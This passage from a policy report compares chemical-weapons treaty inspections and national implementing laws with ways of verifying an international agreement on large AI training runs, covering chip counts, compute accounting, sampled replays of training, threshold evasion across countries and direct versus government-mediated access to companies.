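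*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre and inspectors' cameras pointed at the chips, which would show whether anyone added or removed chips between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) offers a less laborious way to repeat a count, in which staff carry a camera through the building while an auditor directs them remotely.

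Electricity use provides another check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates ten megawatts with about 10,000 H100-class chips. If the extra chips were running, the site's meter should show roughly ten megawatts more than the declaration implies. But power use alone does not show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

#### Accounting for computation

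The inspectors could also try a version of the material balance, using chip-hours in place of tonnes:

chips × hours = declared training + other work + idle time

Over 175 days, 20,000 chips provide 84 million chip-hours and 30,000 provide 126 million. If the inspectors find 30,000 chips, the company has to explain the additional 42 million chip-hours.

At a chemical plant, inspectors can compare the records with what is in the tanks. Computation leaves no such stock behind, and a chip that spent six months on a secret training run looks the same as one that sat idle. The balance therefore depends mostly on the company's own logs, which makes several practices from chemical plants much less useful:

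- **Short notice.** Traces of a banned chemical can be hard to remove in 48 hours, whereas someone can delete or rewrite an ordinary computer log in minutes. The reference agreement therefore requires tamper-evident records from the start of a run.
- **Logging off computers.** At a chemical plant, this protects unrelated secrets while the physical evidence stays in view. At a data centre, most of the evidence is on the computers.
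- **Blacking out records.** A common way to make a file tamper-evident is to compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Blacking out a customer's name alters the file too, so the fingerprint no longer matches. The company would have to fingerprint each entry separately in advance, so that it could withhold one and still prove that the others were genuine.
- **Checking equipment at the airport.** A host team can compare a gas detector with an approved list. A device that connects to a data centre's network could contain hidden software that copies secrets, and finding it may take specialists much longer than a few hours.
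- **Erasing inspectors' drives.** British escorts make sure that the inspectors' computers are wiped before they leave. This would not help if a device had already sent the data elsewhere.

Fingerprints might replace some of these practices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that fingerprint all data entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints. If they questioned a record, the company would send the original data to a separate secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. The proposal covers the design of the device and leaves physical monitoring of the site to others.

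#### Taking a digital sample

A digital version of chemical sampling would repeat small parts of the declared training run. *SciCheck* (2026) describes such a method for checking scientific work. The developer divides a run into short segments, saves the model's state at the start and end of each, and records the data used. It then commits to these files by fingerprinting them. The segments to check are chosen at random only after this step, so the developer cannot prepare just those. A checker loads the starting state, repeats the segment and measures how close the result is to the saved end state.

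If a fraction *p* of the segments is false, checking *k* random segments will find at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one segment in ten were false, 30 checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a thousand were false, the same chance would require about 3,200 checks.

To repeat a segment of training, the checker needs the model's weights, which the host team has to protect. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to repeat the segment inside a protected part of a computer that reports only whether it passed or failed. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can physically secure. They also warn that it will probably be possible to evade such technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

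Repeating parts of the run would also be slow. Suppose the company divided its 175-day run into 10,000 segments of about 25 minutes each. A secure cluster of 200 similar chips, one hundredth the size of the company's cluster, would need about 42 hours to repeat one segment and more than seven weeks to repeat 30. The results would come too late for the inspectors' findings, which are due within 24 hours of the visit. The company's own cluster would be much faster, but using it would interrupt the company's business and require the inspectors to trust its machines.

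It is difficult to leave sampling until a visit, because the copies of the weights would have to be stored until then. At two terabytes each, 10,000 copies would fill 20 petabytes. *SciCheck* avoids this by selecting segments while the run is under way and deleting most of the others. An inspectorate using this method would have to start sampling months before its inspectors arrived.

Even a perfect match would provide no evidence about what the other 10,000 chips were doing, because the inspectors would have repeated only the declared training run. A chemical sample, by contrast, can reveal a substance that nobody declared. To learn what the other chips were doing, the inspectors would need reliable records of the site's other work, or sensors installed before that work began.

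#### A larger job for the host team

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, but only three included repeating declared work. The control system Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient starts by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which is much more demanding than an occasional four-day visit. If the host country wanted its own officials present throughout, as at a chemical plant, it would need a permanent host team at every monitored site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which would limit the number of sites.

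The host team would need people who understand data-centre hardware, training software and information security. It would also need a way to handle military customers. If their work ran on the inspected cluster, a rule like the US ban on releasing military technology could stop the team from explaining part of the computation to inspectors. Running that work on separate machines would make the remaining computation easier to count, provided that the inspectors could confirm the separation.

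A data centre would need a facility agreement before a large run started. The chemical rules already require such an agreement for a new American Schedule 1 plant before it may produce more than 100 grams a year. A data centre's agreement would have to specify which logs the company keeps, where the sensors go, who examines the inspectors' devices and where the repeated calculations take place. Companies replace chips and software often, so the government and the inspectorate would have to revise it far more often than an agreement for a chemical plant.

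## Implementing legislation, and the countries that lack it

When an American company refuses to admit OPCW inspectors, officials can ask a judge for a warrant because Congress passed a law that allows it. Such laws, called implementing legislation, turn a state's treaty duties into duties of companies and individuals, and penalize those who ignore them. In July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, a third of its States Parties had not reported having even the minimum set of these laws.

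### From a treaty promise to a company's duty

In some countries a treaty becomes part of national law as soon as the state ratifies it, while in others parliament must first pass an act. Either way, the Chemical Weapons Convention needs further legislation, because it sets no prison terms and gives no national official the right to enter a factory.

The OPCW expects every State Party to adopt a minimum set of laws, the initial measures, even if the state has no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists seven:

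1. definitions of the Convention's main terms, such as "toxic chemical";
2. controls on scheduled and toxic chemicals, including reports of imports and exports;
3. a ban on the activities that the Convention forbids;
4. penalties for breaking the law;
5. criminal liability for nationals who break the ban abroad;
6. a legal basis for more detailed regulations;
7. a National Authority.

States with declarable plants also need measures covering company reports on production, licences for Schedule 1 facilities, access for inspectors and the protection of confidential information.

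Suppose the sales manager of the thiodiglycol plant knowingly supplies someone who is making mustard gas. The ban and the penalties let prosecutors charge the manager and the company. If the manager moves abroad and does the same there, the home state must still be able to prosecute. The Convention requires states to cover conduct abroad only by "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a state can meet its obligation without covering the company's foreign subsidiaries.

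For the plant's annual report, the state has to declare figures that only companies have, so its law must require them to hand the figures over and must punish those that refuse. The rules on access must cover challenge inspections as well as routine ones, and must ensure that the plant's staff help the inspectors. The company also needs a confidentiality law that punishes officials who leak its secrets.

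Most of the detail belongs in regulations. An act might require companies to report listed chemicals, while a minister sets the forms, quantities and deadlines and can change them without going back to parliament. As VERTIC notes, Article VI also requires states to avoid hampering their economic and technological development, which is a reason not to ban every listed chemical, even though a ban would be simpler.

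A government cannot excuse a treaty breach by citing a gap in its own law. A government that wants to comply can therefore still break the treaty if a company refuses to admit inspectors and no domestic law lets the government compel it.

### Two criminal cases

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that a friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over several months Bond spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, under the 1998 act implementing the Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

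The charge fitted the wording of the act, which, like the Convention, treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder has a permitted purpose, such as industry or research. Otherwise someone could escape the ban by using an unlisted poison. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Six of the nine justices held that Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover a local assault, which US states normally prosecute. They left the act in place for crimes such as terrorism and assassination. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought that the act plainly covered what Bond had done, and that Congress had no power to go that far.

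In the second case, a criminal court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies in 2019 of sending chemicals to Syria without the necessary licences. The shipments included isopropanol, a common solvent and disinfectant that is also an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. Isopropanol is not on any of the Convention's schedules. The case rested on European Union sanctions, which had required a licence for sending concentrated isopropanol to Syria since 2013. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone intended to make sarin, or that the shipments had reached a weapons programme.

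A missing licence is much easier to prove than a weapons plot. The Belgian case also shows that a country could have all seven initial measures and still be unable to punish a similar sale, because the rule the exporters broke came from outside those measures.

### How many states have the laws

In October 2003, six years after the Convention took effect, its members agreed on an action plan to speed up legislation. By then, about 60% of them had told the OPCW what laws they had, and about a third said their legislation covered all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). In 2013 the members replaced the criteria for judging national laws because they considered the old criteria obsolete and ineffective, so earlier figures are not strictly comparable with later ones.

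The table gives the OPCW's counts under the newer criteria. The Convention had 189 States Parties at the time of the 2013 count and has 193 now.

| Measure | States in 2013 | States on 31 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all implementing legislation | 142 | 166 |
| All initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Only some initial measures | 35 | 36 |
| No legislation, or none reported | 47 | 27 |
| Full liability for nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
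| Full legal basis for regulations | 95 | 142 |
| Full rules on inspectors' access | 95 | 118 |
| Full rules on confidentiality | 94 | 127 |

By contrast, 192 states have a National Authority, and only Somalia lacks one. Sixty-two states therefore have an office to correspond with the OPCW but lack some or all of the basic legislation to support it.

More states have banned chemical weapons than have passed all the legislation the Convention requires. In 2025, 153 states reported that they fully prohibited what Article I of the Convention forbids, and 150 had penalties for violations. At least 20 states could therefore prosecute someone for making a chemical weapon even though their legislation was incomplete in other ways.

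Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a statement by non-governmental organisations to the member states, that the number of states with all initial measures rose by only two in a year. The average since 2013 has also been about two a year, and at that rate the remaining 63 states would need more than three decades to adopt them. In March, the OPCW (2026) counted 131 states with all initial measures, 36 with some and 26 with none or none reported. That leaves 62 states rather than 63, probably because the Marshall Islands adopted its law in September 2025.

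### The limits of self-reporting

All these figures depend on what governments tell the OPCW. In March 2025 it asked every member for an update, and 136 replied. It generally kept the previous entry for those that did not. Kiribati and Niue are therefore counted as having all initial measures based on updates from 2010, three years before the present criteria existed. At least seven of the 166 states that report legislation have never sent the OPCW any of the text.

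Some governments reported less complete laws in 2025 than they had before, and a few corrected their answers when the OPCW asked. The OPCW attributes part of the confusion to poor record-keeping. Several states say they lack a full overview of their own laws on the subject, sometimes because other ministries do not tell the National Authority what they have passed.

For 2013, the OPCW counts 177 states with rules for the first declaration of industrial sites. That figure looks wrong, because only 142 states had any implementing legislation that year. It may include states that had simply sent in a declaration.

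The errors can make a country's legislation look more or less complete than it is. A government may overstate what an old act covers, or its penal code may contain a useful provision that nobody has reported. The totals are good enough to show that dozens of states have serious gaps, but a difference of two or three states from one year to the next means little.

### Where the gaps are, and why

| Region | All initial measures | Some | None or not reported | Total |
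|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 25 | 11 | 16 | 52 |
| Asia | 38 | 11 | 7 | 56 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 18 | 11 | 4 | 33 |
| Western Europe and others | 26 | 3 | 0 | 29 |

Poverty explains only part of this pattern. Burundi and the Central African Republic report having all the initial measures, while Iceland, Andorra and San Marino report having only some. Kenya has belonged to the Convention since it took effect and still has no implementing legislation.

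The OPCW gives several reasons why some countries lack implementing legislation. Some governments have more urgent business. An election can replace the ministers and members of parliament who understood the subject, so officials have to persuade their successors. Ministries disagree about a bill or do not know what stage it has reached, and staff leave without passing on their files. A few countries have nobody with the expertise to draft the law.

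Of the 27 states without reported legislation, 25 had told the OPCW that they were working on a text, so lack of a draft is rarely the obstacle. Some drafts have been stalled for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and plan to start again. The OPCW helps with drafting and invites politicians to The Hague, but only a national parliament can pass the law.

### Countries with little industry

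Tuvalu may not need a chemical weapons act. If a country has no declarable plants, routine inspectors have nothing to visit, and a small parliament has other priorities. The OPCW requires rules on access only from states with declarable sites. Many of the 75 states without full access rules may therefore not need them, although some states with such sites have yet to report any additional measures.

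The argument is weaker for criminal law, because a terrorist group can make or store a chemical weapon in a country with no chemical industry. OPCW investigators have found that the Islamic State used chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW describes the missing legislation as a "significant global legal gap" and wants effective criminal laws in every member state. A country without them could still charge an attacker with murder, but it might have more trouble prosecuting someone who had only bought the ingredients, especially if each was legal to own.

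A government also needs some way of finding out whether it has declarable plants before it can say that it has none, and the usual way is to require companies to report. Without that duty, "no declarable industry" may mean only that nobody has looked. This matters a good deal in a large country with a growing chemical sector, though little on an island with one harbour.

On balance, every state needs the ban, the penalties and the trade reports. A state with nothing to inspect can put off rules on access, but it should have them ready before a plant opens, since a bill may take years to pass.

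### Late declarations, brokers, transit and relocation

Companies and traders can exploit weak laws even in countries that produce nothing.

Late declarations are the mildest problem. Article VI requires a declaration every year, and the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reviews submissions as of the end of March, when the figures for the previous year are due. One slow company can hold up a whole country's declaration. A National Authority that can fine the company can set and enforce an early deadline, as Britain's does, but one without that power can only send reminders. Until the figures arrive, the OPCW has to rely on older ones.

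A broker arranges a sale between other parties and may never handle the goods. In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought thiodiglycol from American and Japanese suppliers for Saddam Hussein's government, which turned it into mustard gas. A court in The Hague convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. The sales took place before the Convention existed, and prosecutors had to prove that van Anraat knew what the chemical was for. A country can prosecute such a broker if its laws cover what its nationals do abroad, but a licensing rule for brokers would be easier to enforce and could stop the sale.

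Transit causes a different problem, because a container may spend a week in a port between the seller's country and the buyer's. No company in the port's country made, bought or sold the chemical, so nobody there has anything to declare. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, requires all states to control transit and exports. The initial measures require less, and Walsh and colleagues list controls on imports, exports and transfers among the further laws that states should pass after completing them. A state with a perfect record in the OPCW's table may therefore be able to report a suspicious shipment but have little power to stop it.

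A firm could avoid reporting duties by moving to a country that lacks them, but this is hardest for chemical producers. A chemical plant is expensive, takes a long time to build and needs trained staff, and satellites can photograph it. A trading firm can move much more easily because it needs little more than an office and a bank account.

### Full legislation and accusations against Russia

Russia reports that its laws cover all initial measures, and it updated its entry in 2025. Several governments nevertheless accuse it of using chemical weapons, which it denies. In October 2025 Britain's representative, Rampling, cited Dutch and German intelligence findings and Ukrainian reports of more than 10,000 breaches in *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

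OPCW experts have visited Ukraine three times and confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas, in several samples from the battlefield. Police may use CS against rioters, but the Convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The samples show that the gas was there, but not who released it. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), allegations against both sides are increasing, and Russia has asked for a technical visit of its own. The OPCW has a mandate to identify perpetrators in Syria, but it would need a new decision by its member states to do so anywhere else.

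A second accusation concerns the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their investigations had found epibatidine in samples from his body. Epibatidine is a frog toxin that chemists can also make in a laboratory. The Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill someone is a chemical weapon under the Convention, wherever it comes from, but he did not say who was responsible.

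If even some of these accusations are true, Russia's laws did not prevent the violations. A criminal law depends on police, prosecutors and judges, who are unlikely to act against soldiers or agents carrying out their own government's orders. The Director-General says that Article VII requires every State Party to be able to investigate alleged chemical attacks itself, but this ability is mainly useful against private citizens and helps little when the suspect is the state. Sudan also reports having all the initial measures, and the OPCW calls the allegations of chemical weapons use in its civil war a serious concern.

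Syria, which has no implementing legislation, shows that goodwill is not enough. OPCW investigators have concluded that the air force of its former government dropped chemical weapons, and no domestic statute would have stopped that government. The new authorities have given inspectors access and tens of thousands of documents. Yet in January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that they had asked Syria's National Authority to safeguard, and found them gone. The National Authority's officials said they did not know where the cylinders were. A day later the Syrian authorities said that someone had removed them in December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

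The OPCW's table therefore records only whether a state says it has the legal means to control people and companies in its territory. It does not cover whether the government itself obeys the treaty, or whether its officials can make other parts of the state cooperate.

### Slow changes to the chemical list

States also have to keep their laws up to date. In November 2019 the Convention's members agreed to add several groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, including Novichok-type nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The changes took effect for every State Party on 7 June 2020.

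Five years later, 82 of the 193 states had carried the changes into national law or needed no amendment. Another 12 were working on it. The remaining 99 had either done nothing or not told the OPCW, so the number that had done nothing may be lower. In Eastern Europe, where every state reports having all the initial measures in place, only 12 of 23 had dealt with the new list. Walsh and colleagues describe national implementation as a continuing task.

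Much depends on how the original law refers to the list. The OPCW found at least four methods:

- Some states copied the schedules into the act itself, so parliament usually has to amend it.
- Some put the schedules into regulations or administrative directives, which a ministry can often change alone.
- Others added the chemicals to a national control list that also covers other sensitive goods.
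- Others refer directly to the list in the Convention, so a change there may apply at home without further action.

The direct reference is fastest, but it lets a vote in The Hague change what a company must do, and parliament may not want to hand over that power. Criminal courts also expect people to be able to find out what is forbidden. A government could meet that expectation by publishing each change and allowing a short period before penalties apply.

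The general ban limits the damage from an outdated list, because it covers every toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. A country with such a list may still be able to prosecute a person who makes a Novichok agent for an attack. But it lacks routine control over the agent, so a laboratory there might be able to make a small quantity for research without a licence and without the National Authority knowing.

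### Laws for an AI agreement

The most powerful computing clusters are in a few countries, above all the United States and China. This helps the reference agreement, because if the ten or so countries with the largest clusters had good laws, inspectors could reach most of the sites that matter, even if a hundred other countries had none. The treaty could therefore be written to take effect for a host country only once that country's laws on reporting, access and confidentiality were in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention set no such condition, and most of India's implementing act came into force eight years after the convention became binding on India.

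The advantage shrinks because developers can rent computing power abroad. A company based in a country with no AI law could rent a cluster in a second country and train a model there for 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the illustrative threshold of 10²⁶. It could then copy the unfinished model to a rented cluster in a third country, train it for another 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and finish with the same amount in a fourth. The total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, but no cluster operator would have seen a run above the threshold. The company could move the model between countries by file transfer, without having to build a new plant as it would to move a chemical process.

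Two rules would help. Operators would have to report large customers as well as large runs, wherever those customers are based. Developers would have to add up all the computation that went into a model, including earlier stages in other countries. The second rule has to bind the developer in its home country, so that country needs a law even if it has no data centres. The rule should also name companies explicitly. If the agreement copied the chemical treaty's rule on "natural persons", a developer's engineers could be liable for a run abroad while its foreign subsidiary was not.

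Cloud brokers, who buy computing time in bulk and resell it, would need similar duties. An operator may know only the broker, while the broker knows the customers but not what they run. A country that the data only passes through can contribute much less than a port does in the chemical trade, because it may be unable to tell a model's weights from any other encrypted file.

Delay would also matter more for AI than for chemicals. Inspectors can still examine a chemical plant whose declaration is three months late. A large training run could be over by then, so the law would need to forbid developers to start before filing their reports. That would give prosecutors an offence as simple as the Belgian one. They would have to prove only that the run was large and undeclared, without showing whether the model was dangerous or what its makers intended.

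Definitions are the part of implementing legislation most likely to fail. A computation threshold would need frequent revision. If states adopted each new figure as slowly as they adopted the chemical list of 2020, more than half of them could still be using the original number after five years. Developers could then choose the country whose threshold suited them best. A national law would be safer if it referred directly to a technical annex of the treaty, or let a minister adopt a new figure by order within a fixed number of days.

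A broad offence of evading the agreement could cover tricks that the annexes' drafters had not foreseen, much as the chemical treaty's general ban covers unlisted poisons. But the *Bond* case suggests that if the offence also covered a university group that had miscounted its chip-hours, a court might narrow it in ways that the treaty's negotiators had not expected. The law should state which runs, which companies and what degree of intent it covers.

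## Direct access to companies or access through their governments

In the reference agreement, the inspectorate reaches companies only through their governments. A treaty could instead keep inspectors out of companies altogether, or let them deal directly with developers. Researchers have proposed AI agreements close to both extremes, and several in between.

### Four degrees of directness

| Degree | What the inspectorate does | Who deals with the company | Existing example |
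|---|---|---|---|
| System audit | Checks whether a state has adequate laws and a regulator that can enforce them | The national regulator | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Escorted inspection | Visits company sites with government officials | The government, with inspectors present | OPCW |
| Direct reporting | Receives data straight from the company's site | The inspectorate for data, the government for entry | IAEA cameras that transmit from nuclear sites |
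| Direct licensing | Gives the company a licence or contract, and can withdraw it | The inspectorate | Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber |

The response to the company that declared 20,000 chips when supply records suggested 30,000 would depend on what access the inspectorate had. In a system audit, the inspectorate would ask how the national regulator counts chips, but would not visit the data centre. In an escorted inspection, it would go there with a host team and count the chips. With direct reporting, it would already have records from the site showing how many chips had been running. If it licensed the data centre, it could suspend the licence until the company explained the difference.

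An international body that deals with companies directly is not necessarily stronger than one that works through governments. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and separates those that coordinate national regulation from those that enforce rules. An enforcement body can work through governments, while the Forest Stewardship Council deals with companies directly but can do little more than withhold its label.

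### The case for working through governments

Treaties bind states, not companies, so governments must agree to an inspection system. This legal constraint does not require a government official to handle every message once the system is running, because a state can pass a law ordering its companies to report directly to an international body. European Union law, for instance, already gives the European Commission powers over AI companies in every member state.

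Supporters of mediation also point out that only a state can force its way into a building or put someone in prison. But foreign governments can also put pressure on a company. The International Maritime Organization audits how well governments regulate shipping and cannot punish anyone, but foreign ports may detain or turn away ships from a country that fails to meet key standards. This kind of pressure works on companies that need foreign business, but inspectors still need the local police to enter a company that would rather lose that business than admit them.

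For AI, the most persuasive argument for access through governments is that it protects companies' secrets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns that an international body's staff could learn a developer's algorithms, data preparation methods and training settings. Hackers could also steal whatever the body stored. If national agencies monitor the companies, they can act as a "firewall" that limits what reaches the international body.

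That assumes a company trusts its own government, but a developer may worry that officials will pass its methods to a rival or the armed forces. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts. The prospect of US government protection apparently did not reassure the industry.

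International bodies can also learn to keep secrets. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to use intelligence from governments. It let only a few staff see this intelligence, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues think similar rules would help with AI, but expect countries with leading developers to withhold some information anyway.

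Daley proposes a technical safeguard called filterability. The monitoring system would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. A company would then depend less on an official for protection. Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

### The case for dealing with companies directly

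Governments have a conflict of interest. They want their own AI companies to succeed, they buy those companies' products, and they may have programmes of their own to hide. An official who finds an embarrassing discrepancy therefore has reasons to settle it quietly. Direct access to companies would bypass that official, but the government could still refuse visas or forbid the company to answer. The company has a conflict of interest as well, and if no national regulator checks its reports, the inspectorate has to catch every false figure itself.

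Mediation also takes time. If a national body reviews a report before passing it to the inspectorate, the report may arrive after a fast training run has finished. Companies can easily avoid this delay for data by sending the same record to both at once. Physical entry is harder to speed up, because an inspector without legal powers would have to ask the government for help anyway. Trager and colleagues even expect national regulators to respond faster than a body modelled on the IAEA, which refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the great powers may argue for months.

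Another argument for direct access is that governments differ so much in what they can do. Dozens of states still lack basic chemical weapons laws, and an inspectorate that monitored companies itself would depend less on the skills of local officials. Trager and colleagues suggest that their international body could monitor a country's companies at its government's request, while the government kept the power to punish them. A small state would save the cost of a specialist agency, and other states might find the results more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its work to that of a lift inspection company, whose certificate people trust more than one from the building's owner. The state would still need its own legislation, because it could not punish a company for a violation that its laws did not cover.

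One international office could know all the leading AI developers, because there are only a few, but not all the places where they might train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of medium and large data centres, those using more than about five megawatts, in the hundreds or thousands. Some run classified government networks. Most have no AI chips, since more than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to other work. Tracking the chips would therefore probably be easier than inspecting every building, but the inspectorate would still need to deal with chip sellers, cloud companies and brokers as well as the leading developers.

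On balance, the arguments for direct access are strongest for data and weakest for entry to sites. A company can send a record abroad in seconds, and sending a copy to its own government lets officials object if a secret was included by mistake. Entering a site without the company's consent requires authority under local law.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave companies to national regulators. To earn a certificate, a jurisdiction would have to adopt the international standards and show that it could enforce them. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work.

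National regulators would issue three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need one for each model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations, and would have to describe the project before starting.
- Companies that train such models would need a licence of their own, which would depend on their security and their past compliance.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too. They would have to account for their chips, report customers who train advanced models and turn away unlicensed ones.

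The thresholds are reasonably consistent, since 1,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of full speed would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations. The 10²⁴ figure is a hundredth of the illustrative threshold in the reference agreement, so the licences would cover many more projects.

Certified countries would enforce the arrangement through trade by banning imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A country would have to adopt these trade rules to be certified itself. Governments usually find it hard to agree on punishing a treaty violator, because each would like the others to bear the cost. Here the punishment would already be in national law, and governments would have to act together to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

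Civil aviation is a precedent for access through governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses other countries' oversight, and can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that oversight falls short. States can also get help to improve. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four other countries went there to train its officials.

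Trager and colleagues cite a fall in airline accidents as evidence that such systems work. There were 41 accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must account for much of the improvement. Their figures for money laundering are more useful. The Financial Action Task Force audits countries' financial laws and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Over almost the same period, the share of chemical treaty members reporting all the initial measures rose only from 57% to 67%. The two shares are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that governments pass laws faster when delay would hurt their banks or exporters.

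The comparison with aviation is also too favourable because unsafe airlines are easier to detect than secret training runs. Airlines fly to foreign airports, where other governments can examine their aircraft, and their failures make the news. A secret training run may leave no trace abroad, so an auditor could find that a country had good laws and a competent regulator and still miss 10,000 extra chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization might also track where AI chips are and who owns them. This would give it some independent evidence, but it would still have no routine way to inspect data centres in a country that monitored its own companies.

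For the reference agreement, certification is therefore a poor substitute for inspection, but it is useful as a condition of entry because it could show that a National Authority has the laws and staff it needs before anyone relies on its declarations.

### Four designs that bring inspectors closer to companies

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give most of the work to national AI safety institutes. The institutes would test models above a computation threshold during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, development would have to stop. The proposal's summary gives the network of institutes the authority to order a pause, but the detailed provisions make governments responsible for carrying it out, so a company that refused would have to deal with its own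 government.

Cloud providers would report how much computation each customer used to a "designated authority". Scholefield and colleagues say only that it "may be beneficial" for an international institution to carry out inspections, because this could reduce suspicion between states. Such inspections would make their treaty resemble the chemical treaty. Without them, nobody from outside would routinely check the institutes, so the treaty would be even less direct than a system audit. Unlike certification, the treaty would ideally cover military models too. Officials would also have to judge how dangerous a model is, and institutes in rival countries might disagree.

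The reference agreement is based on Daley's proposal, which combines direct reporting with escorted inspection. The proposal is somewhat more direct than the agreement because it has no National Authority between the company and the joint secretariat. Daley argues that a system that discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning, which is a good reason not to let a ministry delay the records.

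The monitoring network that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would receive some measurements directly from companies that volunteer them, but much of the rest of its data would probably come through governments. Its most original feature is an automatic trigger that would start a challenge inspection when it detected an unusual pattern of computing, so that no government would have to accuse another. The researchers note that states have tended not to request such inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. A trigger would remove that obstacle, but inspectors would still need the host government to let them in. The trigger would also need careful calibration, because an ordinary commercial customer could set it off by renting thousands of chips at short notice.

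*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes the most central control. Its agency would have separate divisions for tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and controlling research. The draft places its legal duties on governments, but development beyond its limits without the agency's explicit authorisation would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, which gives the agency some of the power of a licensing body. A majority of its Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection, so governments would keep control over the most intrusive visits. Such an agency makes most sense if one violation anywhere could be catastrophic, which is the draft's premise. A government that mainly wanted warning of its rivals' plans would have little reason to give an agency so much authority.

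### American inspectors and Chinese accounting firms

The best recent test of direct access comes from accounting. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and can fine the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including foreign firms that have registered with it. On paper, this is close to direct licensing. The board carries out inspections in more than 50 jurisdictions, but the Chinese authorities blocked them in China.

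Neither a 2013 memorandum nor a 2016 plan for a trial inspection of one Chinese firm ended the dispute between the United States and China over audit inspections, according to Orrick's *The U.S. and China Reach Agreement on Audit Cooperation* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes nearly 20 years of American efforts to gain access.

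In 2020, Congress passed a law that would bar companies from trading on American markets if a foreign government obstructed inspections of their auditors for three years in a row. The board's finding of obstruction applied to a whole jurisdiction, as Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* explains, so one firm could not avoid the ban by cooperating alone. In August 2022, after the board had ruled against China once, the United States and China signed a protocol on inspections.

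The protocol gave the board the right to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, to see the complete working papers, and to interview anyone involved. A fact sheet by the PCAOB (2022) describes how the board tested these rights. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, examining eight audits by two firms. They deliberately included kinds of audits that China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned companies. They read thousands of pages and asked for two batches of documents by set dates, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The board concluded that it had complete access.

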